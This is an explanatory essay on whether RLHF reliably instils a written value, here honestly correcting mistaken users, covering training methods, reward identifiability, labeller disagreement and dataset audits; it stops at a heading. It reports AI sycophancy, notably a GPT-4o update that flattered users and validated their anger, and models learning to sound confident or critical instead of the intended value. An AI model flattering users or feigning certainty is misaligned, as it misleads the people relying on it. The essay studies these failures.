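# Does RLHF Reliably Turn Preference Data into a Particular Written Value?

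## What it would mean for training to transmit a written value repeatably

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person compares two or more of a language model's responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then makes responses of the preferred kind more likely. Developers use RLHF partly to give models values they have first written down. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, both of which describe in ordinary prose how a model should behave. Turning such a document into a finished model takes several stages of training, each involving choices and some luck. So a developer can ask whether the finished model holds the written value, and whether running the same process again would produce a model with the same value.

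One example of a written value is that a model should tell users when they are wrong, even if they would rather not hear it. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, includes a similar value. It says Claude should be honest with people "even if it's not what they want to hear", and it rules out the white lies that many people think harmless. It also warns that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

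Suppose a user wants help with a letter telling the family about a savings plan. In the draft, the user promises that an account paying 5 percent a year will double their money in ten years. With compound interest, the money grows by only about 63 percent in that time, and doubling takes a little over fourteen years. The user is pleased with the plan and has not asked anyone to check it. Under the written value, a good response helps with the letter and points out the mistake.

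### From raw text to a trained model

*Lecture 1* of Lambert's course on RLHF describes a language model as a system that assigns probabilities to text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Pretraining adjusts the model until it predicts tokens well across an enormous body of text, which produces the base model. That text includes examples of both patient teaching and flattery, so the base model can continue the conversation about the savings letter in either manner.

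The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the now-classic pipeline that OpenAI used to turn its GPT-3 model into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned the model on roughly 13,000 prompts. For the savings letter, a contractor might write a reply that tidies the prose and corrects the arithmetic.

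The next step is to collect comparisons. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and each ranking gives 6 to 36 pairs. Such comparisons are called preference data. Labellers on other projects often grade how much better one response is, but Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that training commonly reduces the grade to a choice of one response over the other. In this example, the pair might be a warm, polished letter with the error left in and an equally polished one with a note about the interest. A labeller who applies the written value picks the letter with the note.

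A second network, the reward model, is trained on these choices to score any response, giving preferred responses higher scores than rejected ones. In the last stage, optimisation, the language model generates responses to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model toward responses that score well. If this goes too far, the language model drifts into text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from a fixed copy of the starting model, called the reference model. Lambert explains in *Training Overview* that a single setting controls the strength of this penalty, and that raising it keeps the model closer to its starting point but leaves less room to increase reward.

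Current training recipes are longer. The fully open Tülu 3 recipe uses about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts. According to Lambert, leading models by 2026 go through many rounds of training, and some developers train separate specialist models and merge their skills into one model. The developers of the most complex models have not released full details, so outsiders cannot rerun their training. Experiments on repeatability have to use smaller, simpler versions.

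### Four training methods

Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which compares the reward for a response with an expected reward and makes tokens that did better than expected more probable. Another learned network, the value function, estimates the expected reward (*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, 2026). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, limits each step by clipping. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the rewarded direction, moving it further does not improve the training objective. With the fraction at 0.2, for instance, the incentive to raise a probability stops at 1.2 times its old level.

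*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the language model directly on the stored comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, measuring both against their probabilities under the reference model, and it makes the largest adjustments for pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. The model generates no new responses during training, so if the stored pairs include no mistaken users, training provides no direct evidence about how to treat such users.

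*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) also removes the reference model. It scores a response by its average log probability per token, which corrects for length, and trains the model so that the preferred response outscores the rejected one by a set margin. Meng and colleagues objected that DPO can rank a pair correctly relative to the reference model while the trained model still gives the rejected response the higher average log probability. In their DPO runs, the preferred response had the higher average in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO has no explicit penalty for drifting from the starting model, but they found that drift stayed low in practice, which they attributed partly to a small learning rate and varied data.

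Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipping and the penalty for moving away from the reference model, but drops the value function, which is typically as large as the model being trained. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the replacement. The model writes several responses to one prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If four replies about the savings letter earn rewards of 2, 4, 4 and 6, their adjusted scores are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, so GRPO reinforces only the highest-scoring reply and discourages only the lowest. If all four replies leave the error in, GRPO still reinforces the highest-scoring one, and the model learns nothing from that round about correcting people.

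### Where a value can get lost

The written value passes through four steps: from text to labels, from labels to a reward signal, from the reward signal to a trained model, and from the model to its behaviour in new situations.

People have to turn the written value into labels, and people given the same instructions label differently. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from random choices. This is quite high for such a complex task, as Ouyang and colleagues note, but the labellers still disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. The instructions can also prioritise something other than the value the developer cares about most. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness first when judging training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is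 what we really care about".

The text on honest correction leaves room for judgement. Askell and Carlsmith discuss a user whose pet has died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. They write that Claude should not necessarily say that nothing could have been done, but could point out that hindsight brings a clarity the owner did not have at the time. One careful labeller might prefer that reply, while another might mark it down as evasive. Lambert warns that sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive agreement, often falls outside the criteria labellers are given. Lambert also notes that "chosen" means only better than the alternative, so when both letters promise doubled savings, one still enters the data as the response to favour.

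Training must then turn the labels into a reward signal. A reward model learns whatever separates preferred from rejected responses, so if the letters with corrections also happen to be longer, rewarding length fits the data about as well as rewarding honesty. Commercial systems also combine several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released on April 25, 2025, that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, although the Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. In the company's early assessment, the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Part of the fault arguably lies a step earlier, in how the labels relate to the written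 text, because users click thumbs-up on what they like and have no reason to consult the Model Spec.

Training can produce a poor model even when the reward signal is sound. PPO and GRPO can reinforce a correction only if the model sometimes writes one. A heavy penalty for diverging from the reference model preserves some of that model's habits, including a tendency to agree with the user. In DPO runs, Meng and colleagues found that a model can meet its training objective on a preference pair and still assign the rejected response a higher average log-probability per token.

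The last link is behaviour in new situations. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives four reasons why the company's models do not fully match its document. Training can lag behind revisions of the text, it can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the text, and it cannot cover every situation. A model can also produce the right outputs in training "for unintended reasons", which causes the most trouble for anyone testing it. A model that has learned only to fix arithmetic would correct the savings letter and pass every similar test, but it might still agree with a user who misremembers a doctor's advice. "Fix arithmetic" is a rival value here, meaning a different value that fits the same training comparisons equally well.

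### Repeatability and fidelity

Repeatability is how closely models' values agree across repeated runs of the same training process. Fidelity is how closely the value a model acquires matches the written one. A training process can have either without the other.

A hypothetical test has 100 conversations. The user is mistaken in 80 of them and right in the other 20, so a model that holds the written value will object in exactly those 80. Two developers each train ten models and count each model's objections.

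| Process | Objections in each of ten runs | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52, 51, 53, 52, 50, 52, 53, 51, 52, 54 | 52 | about 1 |
| B | 62, 97, 71, 88, 80, 93, 66, 84, 75, 84 | 80 | about 11 |

Process A is highly repeatable and unfaithful: every run lets at least 26 mistakes pass. Process B is right on average, and each of its runs lands closer to 80 than any run of A. But a developer releases one model and not an average of ten. B might yield the model that scored 62, which misses at least 18 mistakes, or the one that scored 97, which must have objected to at least 17 users who were right. The remedies differ as well. A's fault turns up every time, so its developer can look for the cause in the labels or the reward and change it. B's developer can train ten models and keep the best, at ten times the cost and only with a test good enough to tell which is best. (Totals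 can flatter a process, too. Two models that each object in 52 conversations could have as few as four of those conversations in common.)

Developers already publish measurements of fidelity. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI models on 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the tested models, graded each response for compliance. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the prompts do not reflect how often each situation comes up in real use. The figures also don't measure repeatability, because each describes a single released model. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-5 Thinking would have scored 89 percent or 80 percent if it had been trained a second time.

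### The same process, except for what?

Reruns always differ in some way, and what their agreement shows depends on what changed. The smallest change is to the random seed, a number that determines a run's random choices, such as the order of the data and the initial weights of any newly added part of the network. If ten runs differ only in seed, the spread in their results measures the effect of these random choices. Changing the base model tests whether the value depends on pretraining. Switching between PPO and DPO tests whether it depends on the training method, and hiring new labellers tests whether the written text or the particular people reading it determined the labels.

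Ouyang and colleagues tried a version of the labeller test while developing InstructGPT. They split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time, using three seeds. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers they had learned from 72.4 percent of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6 percent of the time, a drop of less than three points. This is encouraging, but the test covered only the reward model, and overall accuracy could hold steady even if judgements about honest correction, perhaps a small share of the pairs, changed a lot. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as aligned to the preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values at large.

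Consistent results at one level do not guarantee consistent results at the next. The ten runs of process A might all have started from one base model, and ten more from another base model might cluster just as tightly around 75. A claim that "this process transmits honest correction repeatably" is therefore incomplete without a statement of what varied and what stayed fixed. Agreement across seeds may be enough for a developer rerunning last month's recipe, but a developer who wants the same written value in the next generation of models needs agreement across base models, and probably across methods and labellers as well.

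It can be hard to change the base model while keeping the preference data fixed. Lambert reports a common working assumption that preference data works best when its responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one. A developer who switches base models will therefore tend to collect new comparisons, so both the model and the data change. Reusing the old comparisons isolates the effect of the base model, but trains it on responses it might never have generated.

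### What the experiments measure as a value

In reinforcement learning, "value" means a numerical estimate of future reward, as in PPO's value function, while in discussions of alignment it means a moral principle. Lambert observes in *The Nature of Preferences* that RLHF papers do not always distinguish the two meanings. Only the moral sense matters when asking whether training transmits a written value to the model.

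Experiments measure something narrower than a principle. Some record a model's stances on contested questions, such as whether a friend should speak up about a doomed business plan. Others give the model survey items written for people and record how strongly it agrees with them, for example that a painful truth is better than a comforting falsehood. Word rankings compare the scores a model gives to single words, such as "honesty" and "kindness", as answers to a short prompt. Dilemmas make the model choose between two goods, such as correcting a grieving user or comforting them.

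Each of these can reveal a difference between two training runs, which is evidence that the runs did not produce the same model. Agreement is weaker evidence that they did. A model could endorse telling painful truths on every survey item and still polish the savings letter without mentioning the interest, because answering a question about honesty is a different task from interrupting a pleased user. Dilemmas are closer to the second task, but they state the conflict explicitly. In the savings letter case, the user asked for help with prose, so the model has to notice the error before it can choose whether to mention it. Directly observing the model correct people would be better still, but would cover only the subjects, languages and kinds of user that the testers thought of. The written value applies to every conversation in which a user is wrong, including those where the user has already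 pushed back twice.

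## What comparisons can and cannot determine in theory

Under the standard mathematical account of RLHF, every run from the same starting model would end in the same behaviour if the developer had unlimited comparisons and a training algorithm that always found the best model for them. That result depends on four assumptions, and real training can violate any of them.

### From choices to a reward

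Most RLHF methods assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, which turns scores into chances of winning. Each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

In the formula, the chance that labellers prefer one response to another depends only on the gap between the two rewards. A gap of 0 gives an even chance, a gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88 percent chance. Developers use the formula in reverse to work out the gap from labellers' choices. If labellers prefer the savings letter with a note about the interest 88 percent of the time, its reward is 2 higher than the other letter's.

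Adding 5 to the reward of every possible reply to the savings letter would leave all these gaps unchanged. Comparisons therefore fix a reward only up to a constant for each prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues treat rewards that differ only by such constants as equivalent. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) points out that the best-fitting reward for a given prompt is otherwise unique if every response wins at least one comparison against every other. If labellers choose the letter with the note every time, a larger gap always fits slightly better, so the labels set no limit on it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) notes that labellers reveal how strong their preferences are if they sometimes make mistakes, and make more of them when two responses are close, but reveal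 only the order of their preferences if they never make mistakes.

### From a reward to a model

RLHF looks for the model with the highest average reward after subtracting the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The solution has a simple form:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model writes response y, π(y|x) is the probability after training, and β is the strength of the penalty. The symbol ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. Rescaling removes the unknown constant, because adding 5 to every reward for a prompt multiplies every term by the same exp(5/β). The constant is the only thing about the reward that comparisons leave undetermined, so this gap does not affect the trained model.

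For a given reward and reference model, the formula has exactly one solution. PPO with a reward model and DPO both aim at it by different routes, although SimPO, which has no reference model, does not. Four assumptions connect this solution to the value a developer wrote down:

1. **The labels follow the text.** Labellers choose the response that the written value favours.
2. **The comparisons separate the intended value from its rivals.** Some pairs in the data would come out differently under each rival value.
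3. **The reference model is the same in every run.**
4. **Training reaches the optimum.** The algorithm finds the solution that the formula describes.

### What the reference model contributes

A numerical example shows why the assumption about the reference model matters. Suppose a model can answer the savings letter only with or without the note about the interest. The reward is 2 higher with the note, and β is 1. The formula then multiplies the odds of writing the note by exp(2), or about 7.4. If the reference model writes the note 10 percent of the time, the odds rise from 1:9 to 7.4:9, which is a probability of 45 percent. If the reference model writes it half the time, the probability rises to 88 percent.

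| Reference model writes the note | After ideal training, β = 1 | After ideal training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 36% |
| 10% | 45% | 86% |
| 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 90% | 99% | over 99% |

All of these results assume the same preferences and perfect training. The comparisons and β determine how much training changes the odds from their starting point in the reference model. A lower β brings the final rates closer together but lets the models drift further from their references. With β at 1, raising the 10 percent model to 88 percent would take a reward gap of about 4.2, so labellers would have to prefer the note in 98.5 percent of comparisons. Two developers who share a dataset but not a base model should therefore expect different behaviour even if training works perfectly. Later experiments show how large the difference is in practice.

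### Rival values that fit the same data

Skalse and colleagues showed that several rewards can fit even infinite data equally well. This ambiguity is often harmless, as when the rewards differ only by a constant for each prompt. It becomes serious when a developer learns a reward in one setting and uses it in a very different one. The reward then depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others.

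Suppose every user in the training data is mistaken, and each pair contains one reply that corrects the user and one that goes along with the mistake. The honest-correction value gives a reward of 2 to a reply that is right about whether the user has made an error, and 0 to any other reply. A rival value, "sound critical", gives 2 to any reply that finds fault and 0 to the rest. On every training pair, both values give the correction a reward 2 higher than the other reply, so more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish between the two values.

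Now a new user writes, correctly, that savings at 5 percent will grow by about 63 percent in ten years. Honest correction rewards confirming the figure more highly, while "sound critical" rewards objecting to it more highly. If the reference model confirms the figure half the time and β is 1, ideal training on honest correction raises that to 88 percent, and ideal training on "sound critical" lowers it to 12 percent. An equal blend of the two rewards also fits every training pair perfectly, and it leaves the rate at 50 percent. Other blends can produce any rate between 12 and 88 percent.

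Repeated runs won't necessarily scatter across the whole range. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small image-processing networks to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. Going to crosses and going to red things would have earned the same reward. When the agents later chose between pairs of other objects, they tended to follow shape more than colour. The training reward did not distinguish between the two goals, but the networks' inductive bias mostly led them in the same direction. A language model with a similar bias could learn only to sound critical in ten runs out of ten, a result that would be repeatable but unfaithful to the written value. Where the bias is weak, chance has more influence and the runs may differ.

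In this example, a developer could fix the problem by adding pairs in which the user is right and one of the replies invents a fault, but it is harder to find out that such pairs are missing. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes a method that could help. It takes pairs from six existing preference datasets and 66 values from a constitution. For each value and pair, a language model estimates how likely a judge holding that value would be to prefer either response, or to have no preference. The paper uses these scores to select training data for single values, but a developer could also score honest correction and "sound critical" on the same pairs and count how often the two disagree. A count near zero would be a clear warning that the data has few pairs that distinguish them. However, the check only covers rivals that somebody has thought of.

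### When labellers disagree for unrecorded reasons

So far the labels have come from one consistent reward, but real labels come from many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not available to the reward model, including who the labeller was and how they read the instructions.

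Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning, given comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the alternatives, which ignores how much the choice matters to each person. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of the students giving feedback come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information leaves 80 percent of students worse off by 1 point and the other 20 percent better off by 10. The average effect is a gain of 1.2 points, but the information loses 80 percent of comparisons, so training removes it. Training could discourage honest corrections in the same way, since a note about interest rates mildly annoys many people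 and saves a few from a bad decision. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that when the data leaves out something that affects people's preferences, such as their income, no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons, however many there are.

They then tested reward models on a public dataset in which raters had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They checked how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. The model trained on the helpfulness labels did so for 52.4 percent of prompts, the one trained on the harmlessness labels for 3.7 percent, and the one trained on both for 25.1 percent. The combined model had learned a compromise that neither set of instructions described. A modified reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each response, can reveal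 such a mixture. In one version, the responses themselves accounted for 89 and 77 percent of the variation in scores on the separate datasets, but only 53 percent on the combined one.

Disagreement can also produce preferences that no reward fits. Suppose version A of the savings letter states the error plainly, B hints at it and C leaves it out. One labeller ranks them A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. By two votes to one, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) works through a cycle with these proportions. Each two-to-one result requires a reward gap of about 0.69, so the gaps around the loop would have to add up to about 2.1, but for any actual set of scores they add up to zero.

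If the developer collects all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives every letter the same score. If the developer collects only A against B and B against C, the plain correction scores highest. With only B against C and C against A, the hint scores highest and the plain correction lowest. The labellers are the same in all three cases. Gölz and colleagues describe the fitted reward as belonging to a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everyone's choices. They prove that optimising for this user can leave the average real user far worse off than the best achievable model would, and that the size of the gap depends on how the developer samples the pairs.

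A more detailed reward model does not necessarily solve this problem. Dong and colleagues showed that finer internal representations lose less information about the responses but also expose more cycles. In their experiments, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

A similar loss can occur even when nobody disagrees. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) consider a model that cannot fully tell apart prompts that need different handling. The prompts then act like voters with conflicting preferences. In their small example, the strategy with the greatest total benefit is not the best for any single prompt and loses under the Borda count. They also prove that for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there is some objective for which even unlimited, error-free comparisons lead to a result far below the best available.

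Pooling mainly threatens fidelity. If a developer reruns training on the same pooled comparisons, the best-fitting reward is the same each time. But it can change if the developer hires a different mix of labellers or samples different pairs, even if the written instructions stay the same.

### If people judge by regret

RLHF methods usually assume that labellers judge behaviour by its total reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) argues that people are closer to judging by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best choices available. In one of the paper's examples, every step has a reward of −1, so two paths of two steps each have the same total reward even though only one heads toward the goal. Regret favours the path toward the goal, as most people probably would.

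The same difference can arise in conversation. One reply to the savings letter might consist of tidier prose and an offer to check the figures. It contains no correction yet, so it earns little reward by itself. But the user may well accept the offer, so its regret is small, and a labeller who judges by regret might rate it almost as highly as a reply with the note.

If people judge this way, the trained scores approximate what reinforcement learning calls the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best available reply and negative for anything worse. Knox and colleagues proved that maximising the exact advantage leads to the same optimal behaviour as maximising the underlying reward. Standard language-model training treats each reply as a separate task, so the algorithm stays the same and only the meaning of the scores changes. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows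 that the Bradley–Terry and regret models are equivalent when a response's reward is a discounted sum over its tokens.

The difference between the two views matters when a developer adds up imperfect scores over a longer task, because the constant that cancelled within one prompt can then affect behaviour. In simulated grid worlds, Knox and colleagues found that errors in this constant could lead an agent to end a task early or to avoid ending it. In a chatbot trained over whole conversations, a similar error could favour long or short conversations for reasons unrelated to any labeller's preference. Two training runs might fit the comparisons equally well but differ in the conversation length they favour.

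### Shard theory and the course of training

The optimal-policy formula describes the policy that ideal training would produce, but Skalse and colleagues note that practical reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to produce it. Predicting the results of real runs requires an account of how training proceeds.

Shard theory is one attempt at such an account. *Shard Theory*, an overview by one of the theory's researchers, describes the aim as explaining "the systematic relationships between the reinforcement schedules and learned values" of trained agents. A reinforcement schedule is the pairing of situations with rewards. According to the theory, a reward makes the computations that were active in the network shortly beforehand more likely to run again in similar situations. Computations that keep leading to reward combine into "shards", which influence behaviour in the contexts that activate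 them.

Rewarding the corrected savings letter might therefore strengthen the habits of checking percentages, qualifying good news and sounding stern all at once. The overview predicts that simple agents pick up many such stand-ins for what earned them reward. As with the blended reward in the earlier example, honest correction and "sound critical" would both grow stronger.

A systematic relationship does not imply that developers can write down any value and train it in. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* lists what shapes an agent besides the reward: its initial weights, the learning algorithm, the order of its tasks and its environment. Quintin Pope, a leading shard theorist, said on the podcast AXRP that he doubted there is a method for aligning an AI to whatever goal somebody chooses.

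Shard theory's own proponents have been cautious about it. The overview judged that the theory would probably not work out, and *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* found it hard to extract predictions that an experiment could disprove. Newer evidence supports the broader idea that training is systematic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how behaviours change during reinforcement learning from how common each behaviour is after supervised fine-tuning and how much better than average its reward is. The developers fitted one learning constant to a single run and compared the predictions with results from 318 post-training runs. The comparison suggests that reward and starting behaviour together predict much of the outcome, but it does not test whether shards exist.

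### When early training steers later learning

The opposing worry is path dependence, where what a model learns early changes what it learns later. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) describes how feedback loops can give early experiences too much weight and make separate learners diverge. It also criticises the common practice of reporting only the average or best of several runs, which hides these differences.

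PPO and GRPO contain a loop of this kind, because they reinforce only replies that the model writes. If a model corrects users in 1 percent of its replies, a group of four replies has about a 4 percent chance of containing a correction. If a few corrections happen to appear early in a run and are rewarded, the model will write more of them and receive more reward. In another run, the model may learn warm agreement first and then rarely try anything else. Much of this luck should average out over a long run. Across 10,000 groups, a model that stayed at 1 percent would write about 400 corrections, give or take 20. Chance matters more when the behaviour is extremely rare or the first few updates are large. It matters less in DPO, because every run trains on the same stored responses.

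Earlier training can also affect how quickly a model learns. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) compared copies of a language model on a later task. Copies whose earlier rewards had been unrelated to their answers learned about as fast as copies with no reward training. The authors suspect that the less a reward depends on a model's answers, the less it speeds up later learning, so a noisy grader could have a lasting effect.

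Brown and Young provide the most direct test of whether order matters, although in mazes rather than language models. They trained 96 agents on one goal object and then another. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and valued the second goal's new feature much less. Reversing the stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably. Yet the agents' values depended on their history in a regular way, since a model with only a few parameters predicted their choices well from the sequence of training stages alone.

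This is better news for repeatability than it may sound. A developer who repeats the same stages in the same order also repeats most of the history. Trouble comes when the recipe changes, or when small chance events within a run have effects as large as a change of stage. The three accounts lead to different expectations:

| What changes between runs | Ideal training | Shard theory | Strong path dependence |
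|---|---|---|---|
| Only the random seed | The same behaviour | A similar mix of habits | Possibly quite different values |
| The starting model | The same change in odds, but different final rates | A different mix, because different computations are available to strengthen | Different values, with early differences growing during training |
| The order of two training stages | No difference, if each stage starts from the last and uses it as the reference model | A different mix, which a good theory could predict | Different values, perhaps hard to predict |

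Close agreement among runs that differ only in seed would count against strong path dependence but would fit both ideal training and shard theory. Reversing two training stages would help distinguish between them.

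## Whether labels follow the written value: two cases

The predictions about repeated runs take the labels as given. If labellers prefer the savings letter that leaves the error in, every run learns from that preference, so repeating the process doesn't correct it. Two developers have published enough to show how well their labels followed their written values. In 2022 Anthropic gave crowdworkers a brief instruction about honesty and left most other judgements to them. In 2025 OpenAI had a long public document that discouraged flattery, but it released a model that flattered its users.

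### What Anthropic asked for

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the comparisons that researchers now call HH-RLHF. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose between two possible replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task they picked the reply that was more "helpful and honest". In a separate task they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so that training could favour the other one.

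The written value behind these labels was very short. Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a varied dataset would be as valuable as a smaller, carefully checked one. They were firmer about honesty, telling workers that "lying isn't helpful" and asking them to reward only replies that were both honest and helpful. But they did not expect workers to check many facts, and workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

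When Bai and colleagues reviewed their most prolific crowdworkers, about 20 people had produced some 80 percent of the data. They chose whom to keep mainly by how well and how variedly people wrote, and did not filter by agreement. A later check on about 320 pairs found that Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed about 63 percent of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. That is well below the 72.6 percent that Ouyang and colleagues found among InstructGPT's training labellers, who had detailed instructions and a chat room for questions. Labellers in a separate group that had produced none of the training data agreed 77.3 percent of the time. The figures are not quite comparable, because Ouyang and colleagues compared labellers with each other, while Bai and colleagues compared them with the people who had set the task. Since labellers can agree with each other about the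 wrong thing, their agreement with the people who set the task is a better measure of fidelity.

Agreement this low can greatly weaken a value. Suppose labellers chose the savings letter with the note about interest in only 63 percent of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that implies a reward gap of about 0.53, compared with 2 in the earlier example. With β at 1, ideal training would raise the share of letters in which a model writes the note from 10 percent to 16 percent, whereas the earlier gap would raise it to 45 percent.

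Anthropic's reward models learned much of what the company wanted. On a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, they chose the better reply 86 percent of the time, while people averaged 75 percent. But they made three confident mistakes, all concerning honesty. In the worst, a user asks how American presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant admits it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The other reply is fluent but wrongly gives the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win. The reward models scored the fluent reply much higher. Bai and colleagues caution that a researcher wrote that reply by hand, so it differed from the model-written text in the training data. Still, a polished letter promising doubled savings would have the same appeal.

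### What the comparisons contain

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers had used HH-RLHF to train or fine-tune more than 156 models by 2024. Because of this wide use, several groups have since searched the dataset for the values it carries. Obi and colleagues drew up seven categories of value from philosophy and ethics journals. Five researchers, whose agreement on a shared trial of 200 texts was 0.85 (1 is perfect), sorted 6,501 texts from the dataset into these categories. They put 37 percent of the texts under "Information Seeking", 31 percent under "Wisdom/Knowledge" and 3 percent under justice and rights. Obi and colleagues then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. Justice and rights was the smallest category in each, at 1.8 percent of HH-RLHF and less than 0.2 percent of the others.

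These numbers reflect the topics of the conversations more than what labellers wanted. In one example from the "Wisdom/Knowledge" category, a user asks which branch of the military has the most personnel, and the model replies that the United States military does. The reply doesn't answer the question, but it still counts toward knowledge. Honesty has no category, although trustworthiness appears within "Duty/Accountability", which covers 9.5 percent of the hand-sorted texts. The classifier gives each category almost the same share of preferred and rejected replies, perhaps partly because it read at most 128 tokens and the two texts in a pair are identical until the final reply. The audit is most useful as a warning that some values are scarce in this data. For example, the data contains few comparisons that a developer could use to teach a model about justice.

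In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) examined the labels more directly. They converted each reply in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses data through a few active features at a time, to find 32 recurring contrasts in each dataset. They had a language model describe each contrast in words and kept only the descriptions that predicted where the contrast appeared in new pairs. They then estimated how much each contrast changed a reply's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

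In HH-RLHF, a reply that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question had a win rate 14 points lower than one that answered directly. Giving advice without first asking a clarifying question raised the win rate by 7 points. Each contrast appeared in roughly a quarter of the pairs. The workers may have preferred direct answers because they are usually more useful. But a model could learn from the same labels to avoid expressing uncertainty even when it doesn't know the answer, and Movva and colleagues point to earlier findings that training on HH-RLHF makes models overconfident. The labels could therefore teach "sound sure", which isn't in Anthropic's instructions, instead of "answer when you can".

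The method finds correlations, so workers may have disliked something else about uncertain replies. Movva and colleagues note, however, that a model can learn a feature that only correlates with the labels. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, so the estimates provide little evidence of how workers treated plain errors like the one in the savings letter.

In two of the seven datasets that Movva and colleagues studied, PRISM and Community Alignment, people received exactly the same instruction for starting conversations about values, but the resulting comparisons measure different things. PRISM's replies came from 21 language models and differ mainly in tone and in whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment's replies came from one model, which the developers had prompted for four answers with "diverse values", and they differ more in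 what they recommend. If neither reply in any pair corrects the user, labellers cannot reward correction, however carefully they have read the instructions.

Labels sometimes also reflect the circumstances rather than the labellers' convictions. In Community Alignment, recommendations that stressed environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. This is most likely because the users had asked about something else. A reward model trained on these pairs might still penalise sustainability when a user does ask about it.

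### What a 26 percent rate of "resistance" measures

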